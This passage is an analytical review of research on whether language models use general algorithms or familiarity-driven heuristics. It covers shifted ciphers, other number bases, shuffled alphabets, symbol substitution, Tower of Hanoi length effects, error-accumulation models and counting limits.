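In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave part of their earlier set of tests to a preview of o1, which OpenAI had trained to solve problems through a long chain of thought. Output probability still had a large effect. On shift ciphers, accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable.

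o1 did about equally well on the common and rare versions of all five tasks, so the effect of task probability seemed to have disappeared. But its scores were so high that a difference would have been hard to detect, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was clearly better at sorting into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. On ciphers, it did equally well with shifts of 12 and 13 when the hidden sentence was likely, but better with 13 when the sentence was unlikely.

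The number of thinking tokens a model uses is a second measure, and it can show a difference even when accuracy is near 100%. o1 scored 100% on acronyms made from the first letters of words and 99.9% on those made from the second letters, but it used far more tokens on the second kind. On all four tasks where the researchers varied how probable the right answer was, o1 tended to use more tokens when it was improbable. But token use was almost identical on three of the five pairs of common and rare tasks.

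It is hard to tell from the extra tokens which mechanism o1 uses. They show that unfamiliar material takes o1 more effort, but that is consistent with both explanations. Even a person with a perfectly general method for decoding would stop and check a result that read "jungle of dogs a yet climbing".

Tests on later models mostly run into the same ceiling. Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Strategy-Induct*, tried shift ciphers on models up to early 2025, with 25 words at each shift from 1 to 25. Under a simple prompt, Llama 3.1 405B got 44.2%, GPT-4o 79.5% and o3-mini, a successor to o1, 98.4%. That is 615 words out of 625, and ten mistakes are too few for a comparison of common and rare shifts. All the words were also of the most probable kind, so these scores can't show an effect of output probability. (A different prompt cut o3-mini to 24.6%, a drop that Chen and colleagues put down to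 badly formatted answers.)

In 2023, GPT-4 miscounted letters when the right answer was a less common number, but counting letters has also become too easy. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models together counted correctly 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% of the time with a lot of reasoning. Two of them, both Claude models, made no mistakes either way.

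Familiarity still mattered in 2026 on harder material. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, gave eight models exercises in probability theory. Accuracy averaged 96% on standard problems and 59% on counterintuitive ones, and it fell by over 20% when the researchers disguised well-known problems in new wording. The new wording may also make a problem harder to understand, so this test isolates familiarity less well than changing the shift in a cipher. Reasoning has removed most of the gap between familiar and unfamiliar material on the simple tasks where it was first found. These studies leave open whether the strongest models of late 2026 would still show a gap on tasks hard enough to make them fail.

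### Word probabilities and invented plurals

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) reports that three simple quantities explain up to 98% of the variance in the log probabilities that language models assign to words in ordinary text. This is the highest figure in this literature. The quantities are the word's frequency, its n-gram probability (here, how often it followed the preceding four words in a large collection of text), and how close it is in meaning to the words before it. The study covered 1,418 saved stages of models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, and used sentences that were not in their training data.

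The 98% figure comes from early in training, when the models' predictions followed word frequency most closely. The share of variance explained by the three quantities peaked then, at between 86% and 98% depending on the model. It then fell sharply and leveled off, never dropping below half. It fell furthest in the largest models, during the phase when they began to beat smaller ones on standard benchmarks.

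Even the peak is little evidence about reasoning, because frequency and neighboring words are good guides to most of ordinary text, and any good predictor's output will correlate with them. If one word in a hundred were the answer to a sum, a model could work out every answer with an exact algorithm, and the three quantities could still explain most of the variance because they would account for the other 99 words. Michaelov and colleagues describe how models distribute probability over everyday words, but their result does not show what happens at the few words that require a calculation.

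*Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the plurals of invented nouns, which they could not have memorized. The study used 30 nouns in each of four languages, mostly made by changing the first consonant of a real word ("bocket", "watellite"). Excluding BERT, an older model that failed almost completely, the models did about as well as 160 native speakers. They did best in Spanish, followed by English, Greek and Catalan. The number of people who speak a language, used as a proxy for the amount of training data, predicted the models' accuracy better than the complexity of its grammar did.

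The evidence for that last claim is weak. It covers only four languages. If the number of speakers predicts accuracy, the models should do best in English, then Spanish, Greek and Catalan. If complexity does, the order should be English, Spanish, Catalan, Greek. The two orders differ only in the positions of Greek and Catalan, and the difference in accuracy between those two languages was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). They also have similar numbers of speakers, about 12 million for Greek and 8 million for Catalan.

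Even if the effect is real, it concerns how much data a model needs to learn a rule, while the comparison of 23 with 24 concerns whether a model applies a rule evenly after learning it. A student who has had few Catalan lessons may form Catalan plurals badly without using heuristics in the languages they know well. The same objection applies to some of the rare tasks in the *Embers* studies, since the training data may contain very few examples of the unusual form of Pig Latin. The objection is weaker for a shift of 12, which needs the same rule as a shift of 13 with a different number.

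### Which documents shape an answer

Counts like those of Razeghi and colleagues show how often a number appeared in training, but not what the model learned from the documents that contained it. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) studied this more directly with influence functions, which estimate how much a model's answer would change if a given training document had counted for slightly more or less. The study covered two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 2.5 billion tokens of training data. The models answered factual questions and three kinds of mathematical question: two-step arithmetic, slopes of lines and linear equations.

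For the factual questions, each answer depended mostly on its own set of documents, and the most influential ones often contained the answer. For the mathematical questions, a document that influenced the answer to one question about slopes tended to have a similar influence on the others, even though the numbers differed. The most influential documents usually contained neither the answers nor the results of the intermediate steps, but they often showed how to solve such a problem, with a formula or a piece of code. Ruis and colleagues conclude that for these questions the models were drawing on procedures they had seen in many places rather than retrieving answers.

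This is good evidence against memorization, at least on these tasks. It is weaker evidence for a general algorithm over a heuristic ensemble, because heuristics are also learned from many problems and apply to many problems. In the invented ensemble, the rule that two numbers ending in 6 have a sum ending in 2 could be learned from any page of worked sums, and that page would then influence every answer that uses the rule. Both explanations therefore predict that the same training material will influence answers to many questions.

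The result is consistent with the frequency gaps, because a model can learn a procedure from documents that explain it and still carry it out more reliably on numbers that were common in training. The two studies also measured different behavior, since GPT-J-6B had to give a product at once and the models of Ruis and colleagues wrote out their steps. That difference suggests a sharper frequency test. A model that writes out a sum column by column only needs to know how to add the 100 pairs of single digits and handle the carry, whether the numbers are common or rare. If it relies on those columns, the accuracy gap between common and rare numbers should almost disappear once researchers match the sums for digits and carries. A remaining gap would suggest that the model's answer still depends on the whole numbers, whatever it writes in the columns.

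## Does skill survive when the rule or the notation is changed?

A model that has learned to add should be able to add in base 9 once it knows what base 9 is. The base is the number at which a column carries. In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89, because neither column reaches ten. In base 9, the ones column is 7 + 2, which is nine, so the last digit is 0 and a 1 carries. The next column is 2 + 6 + 1, also nine, so the answer is 100. A set of heuristics learned in base 10 would still answer 89.

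The example is slightly unfair because the sum has no carries in base 10 and two in base 9. A better example is 27 + 45, which has one carry in either base and equals 72 in base 10 and 73 in base 9. Over many random sums the difference nearly disappears, since two random last digits carry 45% of the time in base 10 and 44% in base 9. A model that ignored the instruction and added in base 10 would still get about 24% of random two-digit sums right, because the two bases give the same answer whenever no column carries in base 9.

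### Eleven tasks with one convention changed

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, built eleven pairs of tasks this way and gave them to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM-2. For each changed task they added a comprehension check, a much simpler question that a model can answer only if it has understood the new convention. The table lists the tasks, with running code and writing code in one row.

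| Task | Usual convention | Changed convention | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 10 | Base 8, 9, 11 or 16 | Give the next whole number |
| Running and writing Python code | Positions in a list start at 0 | They start at 1 | Run very simple code |
| Finding a sentence's subject and verb | English word order | Other word orders | Restore the English order |
| Logical deduction | Premises mostly fit common sense | Premises contradict it | Say which version of a premise is true |
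| Locating objects on a map | Usual compass directions | Swapped, rotated or shuffled directions | Give the new directions |
| Drawing an object with code | Upright | Flipped or rotated | Add a line at the top |
| Fingering chords | Standard tuning | One or two strings retuned | Give the first notes on each string |
| Recalling a note of a melody | Usual key | Another key | Give a note of the new scale |
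| Judging a chess opening | Usual starting position | Knights and bishops swapped | Give their starting squares |
| The card game SET | Three cards match or all differ in number | They must do neither | Judge a set under both rules |

The models did substantially worse on the changed versions, with or without a prompt to think step by step, but they usually beat chance. Some of the largest drops were in arithmetic, where accuracy sometimes fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. GPT-4 usually passed the comprehension checks, so misread instructions explain few of its failures. The other models passed less consistently. In the drawing task, GPT-4 could put the line in the right place but leave the house upright, or draw an upside-down unicorn that was hardly recognizable.

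Comparing the changed versions with each other is more informative than comparing them with the usual one. All four models added better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which hardly anyone uses. Closeness to base 10 doesn't explain this, since 9 and 11 are closer, and neither does simplicity, since base 16 needs six extra digits. An algorithm that takes the base as a setting should do as well in base 9 as in base 8. Among the changed guitar tunings, GPT-4 likewise did best on the one guitarists use most often after standard tuning.

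Another of Wu and colleagues' results is weaker evidence of memorization than they suggest. As the numbers grew from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell much more slowly in base 10 than in the other bases. But a noisy algorithm that is more reliable in base 10 would behave the same way. If it gets each column right 99% of the time in base 10 and 80% in base 9, its accuracy falls from 98% to 96% in base 10 and from 64% to 41% in base 9.

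Some of the skill seems to have carried over to the changed conventions, and Wu and colleagues don't claim that the models only recited. Harder versions of a task were harder under both conventions, and models that were better at the usual version were mostly better at the changed one. The researchers also gave GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples of addition in each base. The examples narrowed the gap with base 10, but the gap remained substantial in bases 9, 11 and 16, and the gains were leveling off.

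### The dispute over a shuffled alphabet

In a letter-string analogy, "a b c d" turns into "a b c e", and the solver has to say what "i j k l" turns into. Most people answer "i j k m". In 2023 three psychologists reported that GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 undergraduates on most types of these puzzles, and concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in it. Hodel and West (2023), in their *Response*, suspected that GPT-3 was repeating its training data, so they shuffled the alphabet. Their alphabet begins x y l k w b f z t n and ends p d i c s e, so if "b f z t" turns into "b f z n", "p d i c" should turn into "p d i s". With this alphabet, GPT-3 did substantially worse than people on all but one type of puzzle.

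*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) made the test more systematic, with 263 people, alphabets with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place, and alphabets made of symbols. On the simplest puzzles, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' accuracy fell, most of all with symbols. Averaged over all the alphabets, people solved 75% of these puzzles, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. On harder puzzles the contrast between people and models was smaller, because people did badly too.

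The main control was to ask GPT-4 for the letter after or before a given one in the new alphabet. It always got the next letter right and got the previous one right at least 97% of the time. So it could find neighboring letters in an unfamiliar alphabet when that was the whole question, but it is less certain whether it could do so as one part of a puzzle while giving only a short answer.

The psychologists Webb, Holyoak and Lu argued in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that models do poorly on the shuffled puzzles because these require counting letter positions. They tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code, and it did about as well as people. It got 40 of 60 puzzles right when the answer involved neighboring letters and 30 of 60 when it involved a gap of two. In one set of ten puzzles it got nine wrong,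 and it had not used code to measure the gap between letters in any of those nine, which fits their explanation.

Two of their controls address the possibility that Hodel and West's published puzzles had entered GPT-4's training data. Puzzles with a new alphabet gave nearly the same scores as the old ones. Without code, an older version of GPT-4, trained before the puzzles were published, did about as badly as the newer version.

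The comparison between GPT-4 with and without code is less convincing because it changed two things at once. GPT-4 was prompted to give only the answer when it had no code, but it typically wrote out its reasoning as well when it used code. The written reasoning may account for some of the improvement, and the experiment didn't test written reasoning without code. The improvement could therefore also occur if GPT-4 had no trouble counting but couldn't solve the whole puzzle when giving only the answer.

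Lewis and Mitchell also argue that the puzzles don't require counting. To get from "p d i c" to "p d i s", a solver only needs to find "c" in the list and take the next letter. They are right about what the puzzle requires, although GPT-4 may still have tried to solve it another way.

A second result is harder to blame on counting. In a digit matrix, the solver works out the pattern in a three-by-three grid of numbers and fills in the blank. When the blank moved from the last cell to a random one, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose slightly, from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 could identify the blank's location in all nine positions. Replacing the digits with symbols left its accuracy almost unchanged at 79%. Moving the blank probably hurt GPT-4 because filling in the last cell amounts to continuing the text, which training had prepared it to do. A procedure that worked out the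 grid's pattern and applied it to any cell would work wherever the blank was.

The two sides were partly measuring different things. The critics showed that GPT-4's short answers depended on a familiar order or layout, while Webb and colleagues showed that the same model could solve many shuffled puzzles when it could write out steps and run code.

### New numbers, new wording and new symbols

Other tests keep the rule and change only the surface of the problem. The best known is GSM-Symbolic, in which Mirzadeh and colleagues turned school word problems into templates and filled in new names and numbers. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* (Yan, Lu et al., 2025) cites it and similar work as evidence that accuracy drops significantly when a problem has different numbers or an added irrelevant clause.

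A drop of a few points in such a test may be chance. If a model has an 85% chance of getting each question right, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of about 3.6 points, and the difference between its scores on two independent sets of 100 has a standard deviation of about 5 points. The new numbers may also be larger than the old ones, and a noisy algorithm would make more mistakes on larger numbers even if the method stayed the same. When a test adds irrelevant clauses, a solver might reasonably try to use the numbers in them, because school exercises rarely mention a number that doesn't matter.

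New wording can even improve accuracy. When Yan and colleagues embedded plain additions in everyday sentences modeled on GSM-Symbolic, the small model Qwen2.5-7B did better, with its accuracy on seven-digit numbers rising from 87% to 96%.

Yan and colleagues found a far larger drop when they replaced digits with letters or other symbols and gave the mapping in the prompt, such as "u" for 0 and "c" for 9. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99.8% of ordinary sums right and 7.5% of the rewritten ones. GPT-4o fell from 93.4% to 9.6%, and DeepSeek-V3 from 98.9% to 16.1%. The researchers conclude that the models add by matching patterns rather than by applying a rule.

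The extra steps of converting symbols to digits and back might explain drops this large, though chance can't. A model that adds this way has to make 31 conversions for two ten-digit numbers with an eleven-digit sum. If each conversion succeeds 92% of the time, independently, a model that adds perfectly will get only 7.5% of these sums right. Some sums in the study had up to 20 digits. Length clearly mattered, since Qwen2.5-7B got 29% of the rewritten sums right when the numbers had at most three digits but under 1% overall.

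A second study of the same task supports this explanation. In *Semantic Deception*, De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) gave four models five sums with numbers of three to five digits, ten times each. They also replaced the digits and the plus and equals signs, but put spaces between the symbols. GPT-4o got 94% right when the symbols were meaningless strings of letters. It was therefore very likely able to add in new symbols, although the 9.6% might suggest otherwise.

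De Leeuw and colleagues then chose symbols that together formed ordinary text. In one case "what" stood for 3, "is" for 4, "France" for the plus sign, and so on, so the sum 34825 + 6071 read "what is the capital of France, answer in one word". The table shows how often three of the models gave the correct sum.

| What the symbols form | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless strings | 94% | 100% | 100% |
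| Random words | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| A statement | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| A request for a longer text | 60% | 100% | 94% |
| A question with a one-word answer | 40% | 94% | 88% |

(The fourth model was DeepSeek-R1. Its published scores are the same as GPT-4o's in four of the five rows, which is odd enough to make a copying error possible.)

All five rows use the same sums and need the same number of conversions, so extra steps can't explain why GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 90% with random words to 40% with a question. It always attempted the sum and never answered "Paris", but the familiar text still interfered with the calculation. This interference doesn't show that the model lacks a general procedure. People who can recognize colors are also slower to name a word's ink color when the word names a different color.

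### Base 7 and invented languages

Models trained to reason at length lose less skill when the notation changes. Yan and colleagues had another model score how well each system added the digits in each column. Llama 3.3 70B scored 74% with digits and 1% with symbols. A Llama model of the same size trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 scored 69% with digits and 43% with symbols.

The newest test of arithmetic in another base is in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026). Eight open reasoning models with 1.5 to 120 billion parameters added and multiplied numbers of one to ten digits in bases 10 and 7, with 32 attempts at each problem. The prompt for base 7 explained when to carry. Each model solved every base 10 addition problem at least once in its 32 attempts, but on average a model failed all 32 attempts on 40% of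 the base 7 multiplication problems.

Those two figures differ in both the base and the operation, so comparing them overstates the effect of the base. The models also had to stop after 10,240 tokens. They used an average of 7,391 tokens for base 7 multiplication and 2,702 for base 10 addition, so some failures may be calculations that were cut off at the limit.

The repeated attempts give better evidence about the mechanism. On six-digit multiplication in base 7, a 14-billion-parameter model was right 14% of the time on its first attempt but solved 84% of the problems at least once in 32 attempts. A product of eleven or twelve digits is too long to guess, so the model must have been able to carry out a long calculation, either in base 7 or by converting to base 10 and back, but it usually made a mistake somewhere, as a noisy algorithm would. Similar figures for shorter answers are weaker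 evidence. The smallest model's success rate on three-digit addition in base 7 rose from 8% on the first attempt to 98% within 32, but a model that narrowed each sum down to a dozen candidates and picked one at random would do nearly as well.

A model working in base 7 can convert to a familiar notation and back, but it can't do this with an invented language. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, September 2026) tested GPT-4o and several open models on fictional languages described in plain English, without examples. The languages had rules that are rare or unknown in real ones, so the words that usually go together were often the wrong ones. The study targets a strong form of the "stochastic parrot" claim, which holds that surface patterns, such as which words tend to occur together, explain everything a language model does.

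The researchers collected 50 outputs per model for each language. For every rule, at least one model clearly followed it, and for most rules, most models did. Some translations matched the answer key exactly. These results are good evidence against memorization and against rules that respond only to neighboring words. They are weaker evidence for a general algorithm, because much of the evidence is outputs shifting in the direction the rule predicts, which a set of partial rules could also produce. The exact translations are stronger evidence, since every word had to be right. Zimmerman and colleagues claim only that the models can form some abstractions under some conditions, and add that familiar wording still strongly constrains the output.

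On short problems, the gap between familiar and changed versions has narrowed since 2023. In 2023, models that were nearly perfect in base 10 got almost no two-digit sums right in some other bases. Later, o1 made no mistakes with five-digit numbers written in meaningless strings. The gap persists in small open models when the calculations are long. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, which would probably get every two-digit sum in base 9 right.

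### Telling extra steps from old habits

A drop in accuracy has several possible causes, and a different control tests for each.

| Possible cause | Control | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The model misreads the new rule | Ask a simple question about the rule | It fails that question too |
| The variant needs more steps | Use a familiar task with equally many steps | Accuracy is as low on the familiar task |
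| A habit interferes | Keep the steps and remove whatever triggers the habit | Accuracy recovers |
| The model's rules depend on the old convention | Apply all of the controls above | The drop remains |

It can be hard to match the number of steps in the familiar and changed versions of a task. For sums written in unfamiliar symbols, researchers could write the familiar version in words, as in "two seven plus four five". A model would still have to convert each word to a digit, but it already knows the words. If accuracy fell as far as it does with the symbols, conversion would explain the drop. For base 9, researchers can choose sums with as many carries as the base-10 sums.

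Sometimes the number of extra steps depends on the method. A musician who knows a tune as a series of intervals can start it in any key, while one who knows it only in C has to recall each note and then shift it. Wu and colleagues point out that other keys would be harder for a model using the second method because of the extra step, and that relying on this method may be a sign of overfitting to the usual key. If so, the extra step results from how the model stored the tune, and a control that subtracted its effect would remove part of what the test is meant to detect.

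Habits are a particular problem when the prompt doesn't mention the change. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues subtly altered the conditions of elementary-school problems to identify models that recite a familiar solution. A model that gives the familiar answer may be unable to solve the new problem, or it may have failed to detect the change. Stating the change in the prompt would distinguish between these explanations. If the model then answers correctly, it had a suitable method, and habit kept the model from using it.

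On somewhat harder analogies, the people in Lewis and Mitchell's study also did much worse with an alphabet of symbols. Few would say that they had no general idea of what "the next one" means, so a solver with a general procedure can fail when the material is unfamiliar. A drop in a model's performance is stronger evidence of a heuristic when people given the same instructions show no drop, as with the moved blank in the digit matrices. Even then, a step that is easy for people may be hard for a model.

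If a large drop remains after all these controls, the model's method is probably tied to the usual convention. The method could still be an algorithm, one that always carries at ten. Longer numbers in base 10 test for this better than more unusual bases do.

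## Does accuracy hold as problems get longer?

An algorithm that always carries at ten should add base-10 numbers of any length, even though it fails in base 9, because a longer sum repeats the same step over more columns. The invented ensemble, by contrast, had no entry for four-digit numbers even after its repair. Length is also easy to vary, and a model is unlikely to have memorized the answers to long sums, since there are about 8 × 10³⁹ pairs of 20-digit numbers.

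The trouble is that accuracy also falls with length for a noisy algorithm. If a model gets each step wrong with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never corrects itself, its chances of getting each of the n steps right multiply:

accuracy = (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.001, accuracy is about 90% at 100 steps and 37% at 1,000. A falling curve therefore doesn't exclude a general algorithm.

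An exponential decline in accuracy as problems get longer doesn't establish that a model uses a general algorithm, because some heuristics produce the same curve. In addition, a heuristic that looks only one digit ahead for a carry can't determine whether there is one when the next column adds up to 9, which happens in about 10% of columns. A model that guesses at random in those cases gets about 5% of its digits wrong, even if it applies the heuristic flawlessly. Its accuracy on n-digit numbers is roughly 0.95ⁿ, or 60% for ten digits and 36% for twenty.

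Small differences in accuracy per step also become very large differences in accuracy on long problems. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the formula for the length at which accuracy drops to a chosen level s.

length = ln s / ln(1 − p)

A model that gets 1% of steps wrong falls to 50% accuracy at 69 steps, and one that gets 0.1% wrong falls to 50% at 693 steps. On 200-step problems, the two models would score 13% and 82%. Someone who saw only these scores might conclude that one model had learned the method and the other hadn't.

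### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg to hold disks temporarily. The player may move only one disk at a time and may not place a disk on a smaller one. A short recursive rule solves the puzzle for any number of disks, but n disks take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the shortest solution.

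In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave this puzzle and three others to reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew and was close to zero beyond a size that depended on the model. Near that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves, and began to fail at around eight, which take 255. Putting the recursive algorithm in the prompt made almost no difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving skills that generalize.

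Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the poor results on the design of the experiments. Among other objections, Lawsen correctly pointed out that Shojaee and colleagues counted unsolvable River Crossing puzzles as failures. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet already failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, so the unsolvable cases don't explain all of the poor results.

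Lawsen's objection about output length is weaker. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough to list the moves for 12 disks, and eight disks need only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that the models chose to stop early. In another person's replication, one model's output stated that it was doing this.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, and they did very well, though in only a few trials. This shows that they could state the rule, but not that they could carry it out. They may also have recalled the program, because it is a common textbook exercise.

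The replication *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the output-length explanation more directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still failed at around eight disks, so the length of a single output can't fully explain the failure.

On solvable River Crossing puzzles, the same model handled 100 pairs with a boat for four, but did worst on four or five pairs with a boat for three. With a boat for four, two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, repeating this for about 200 crossings. The smaller puzzles have shorter solutions, but finding them takes search. Comparing different puzzles therefore mixes the effect of length with the difficulty of finding the next move, so only a comparison within one puzzle tests length.

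Sinha and colleagues argue that the models have the right plan for Hanoi but fail to execute it, since they follow it for many moves before their first mistake. To test execution alone, the researchers gave models a list of words with a number for each. Every turn named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But when they had to answer without written reasoning, even the best one, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. With a constant error rate of 1% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half of the runs to include a mistake.

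The error rate was not constant. Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns, and the more mistakes it contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Even with a fully correct record, they were somewhat less accurate than at the start. A noisy algorithm's accuracy can therefore fall faster than (1 − p)ⁿ, because one mistake makes the next more likely. Models that reasoned before answering were not affected by earlier mistakes in this way, and they completed many more steps. Given many words in a single turn, GPT-5 handled over 2,100 steps, whereas DeepSeek-V3 without a chain of thought failed at four.

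One of Shojaee and colleagues' results is harder to explain as slips in a fixed procedure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. The shortest solution for 12 disks begins with the complete solution for 10, so a model that applied the recursive rule would start both puzzles with the same moves. The difference suggests that the model's method depended on the size of the puzzle. This evidence isn't conclusive, since a taller stack also gives the model more to keep track of at every move, and the researchers report the pattern only for some cases.

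### Small errors that add up

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, give a more detailed account of how a model could have the right procedure and still collapse in accuracy on longer problems. Their account concerns attention, the mechanism by which a network weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. A step of long addition should use only two digits and a carry. They suggest that models also give a little weight to irrelevant tokens, and longer problems contain more of these.

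The analysis relies on four assumptions. First, on a given task, the model behaves like a small network that differs only slightly from one that would do the task perfectly. Second, this difference shifts the network's internal result away from the correct one, but the model writes a wrong token only if the shift exceeds a threshold, τ. Third, the largest shift during an answer has q independent components, each drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. Fourth, the typical size of each component is σc, where c is the length of the problem, because the small errors from irrelevant tokens tend to point the same way.

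The answer is entirely correct if the largest push stays below the threshold. The probability of that is

accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2), where r = qσ²/τ²

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole, and γ is the incomplete gamma function. When q is 2, the formula reduces to 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

The parameter r measures the noise per token and determines how long a problem can get before accuracy falls. The average squared push equals the squared threshold at a length of 1/√r, so with an r of 0.0001, accuracy falls at around 100 steps. The parameter q is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one, and a larger q makes the fall steeper. The table compares this curve with the curve for independent slips, with both set to the same accuracy at 100 steps.

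| Length | Independent slips | Accumulating noise (q = 2, r = 0.0001) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 89% | 100% |
| 50 | 80% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 40% | 22% |
| 400 | 16% | 6% |

Noise that accumulates over a long problem doesn't affect accuracy at first, because the model still writes the correct token while the noise is below a threshold. Accuracy then falls much faster than it would if the errors at each step were independent.

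Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all with reasoning turned on, using about 200,000 prompts. The eight tasks were reversing a list, applying a chain of multiplications and additions, choosing non-adjacent numbers from a list to get the largest sum, the Tower of Hanoi, ordinary addition, addition by a prescribed algorithm, binary addition, and multiplication. The formula fitted nearly all the results well.

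They reject (1 − p)ⁿ partly because it fitted the results poorly. They also argue on theoretical grounds that the steps can't be independent. The imprecision in a model's attention stays the same throughout an answer, so if the model misjudges an early token, that token keeps contributing errors to later steps.

For the Tower of Hanoi, Raju and Netrapalli shuffled the disks' labels to make memorized solutions useless, and gave the models a simple rule for finding every move. They varied the number of moves but always used 10 disks, so that stack size would not affect the comparison. Accuracy still collapsed, following the predicted curve. Based on the fitted values of r, the fall comes at around 34 moves for DeepSeek R1 and 115 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Accumulating noise is therefore enough to produce a collapse like the one Shojaee and colleagues found, without any change of method as the puzzle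 grows.

The good fit is weaker evidence that attention is the cause. Raju and Netrapalli chose the normal distribution for simplicity, and the results fitted about as well when the noise grew with the square root of length as when it grew with length itself. Many other explanations that involve a threshold would also produce a curve that stays high and then falls. A further experiment gives some support to the attention explanation. Labeling every digit with its place helped Gemini 2.5 Flash multiply more accurately than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt, which is expected if the labels helped it attend to the right digits. But the prompt with the labels also broke the multiplication into more explicit steps.

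The formula did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on ordinary addition at all, because accuracy varied erratically with length. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model was using different algorithms at different lengths. To check, they wrote a prompt that avoided the word "addition" and told the model to split each number into digits, reverse them, pair them, add each pair, carry, and reassemble the result. Accuracy then followed the formula, although the fitted q was 0.56, which is hard to interpret as a number of competing tokens.

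This exception may be more informative about the mechanism than the successful fits. A single noisy procedure should lose accuracy steadily as problems get longer. If accuracy rises and falls with length more than chance would explain, the model probably isn't using the same procedure at every length. But a smooth curve is only weak evidence for a single procedure, since the one-digit lookahead heuristic would also produce a smooth curve.

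### How far models can count

How steeply accuracy falls also helps to compare explanations. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, gave 205 models strings of identical items, such as the letter "a" separated by commas, and asked how many items there were. They define a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact number more often than not. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. From the oldest models to the newest, the median grew 1.6-fold, while the amount of text models can take in grew about 80-fold.

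Accuracy was close to 100% up to a model's capacity, then fell from above 80% to below 20% over a range of lengths typically a tenth the size of that capacity. The table shows how much longer a problem would have to get for accuracy to fall that far under the formulas above.

| Source of the curve | Increase in length that lowers accuracy from 80% to 20% |
|---|---|
| Independent slips | 7.2 times |
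| Accumulating noise, q = 2 | 2.7 times |
| Accumulating noise, q = 14 | 1.4 times |
| Counting, typical result | About 1.1 times |

Independent slips can't explain such a narrow band at any error rate. Accumulating noise could explain it only if q were about 150, and the largest value that Raju and Netrapalli found in any of their tasks was 14. There seems to be a limit at a particular length. It could come from a set of rules that covers numbers only up to some size, or from the memory available to a general counting procedure. For example, a mechanical counter with two wheels follows a general rule but can't count past 99.

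Changing the symbols helps to separate these explanations, because a general counter should count any item equally well. One leading model counted up to 89 when commas separated the letters but only up to 19 when section signs (§) did. This suggests that its method depends on the particular text, though an unusual separator may also make it harder for a model to tell where one item ends and the next begins. Across 16 models and 11 kinds of string, however, the symbols accounted for only 6% of the variation in capacity (on a logarithmic scale), while differences between models accounted for 77%.

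The wrong answers suggest that a model can keep part of a count when it loses the rest. In one experiment, Gemini 3.7 Flash made 47 errors on counts beyond its capacity, and 32 of those answers were exactly 100 too low. A model that was guessing or had merely lost its place would rarely miss by exactly 100.

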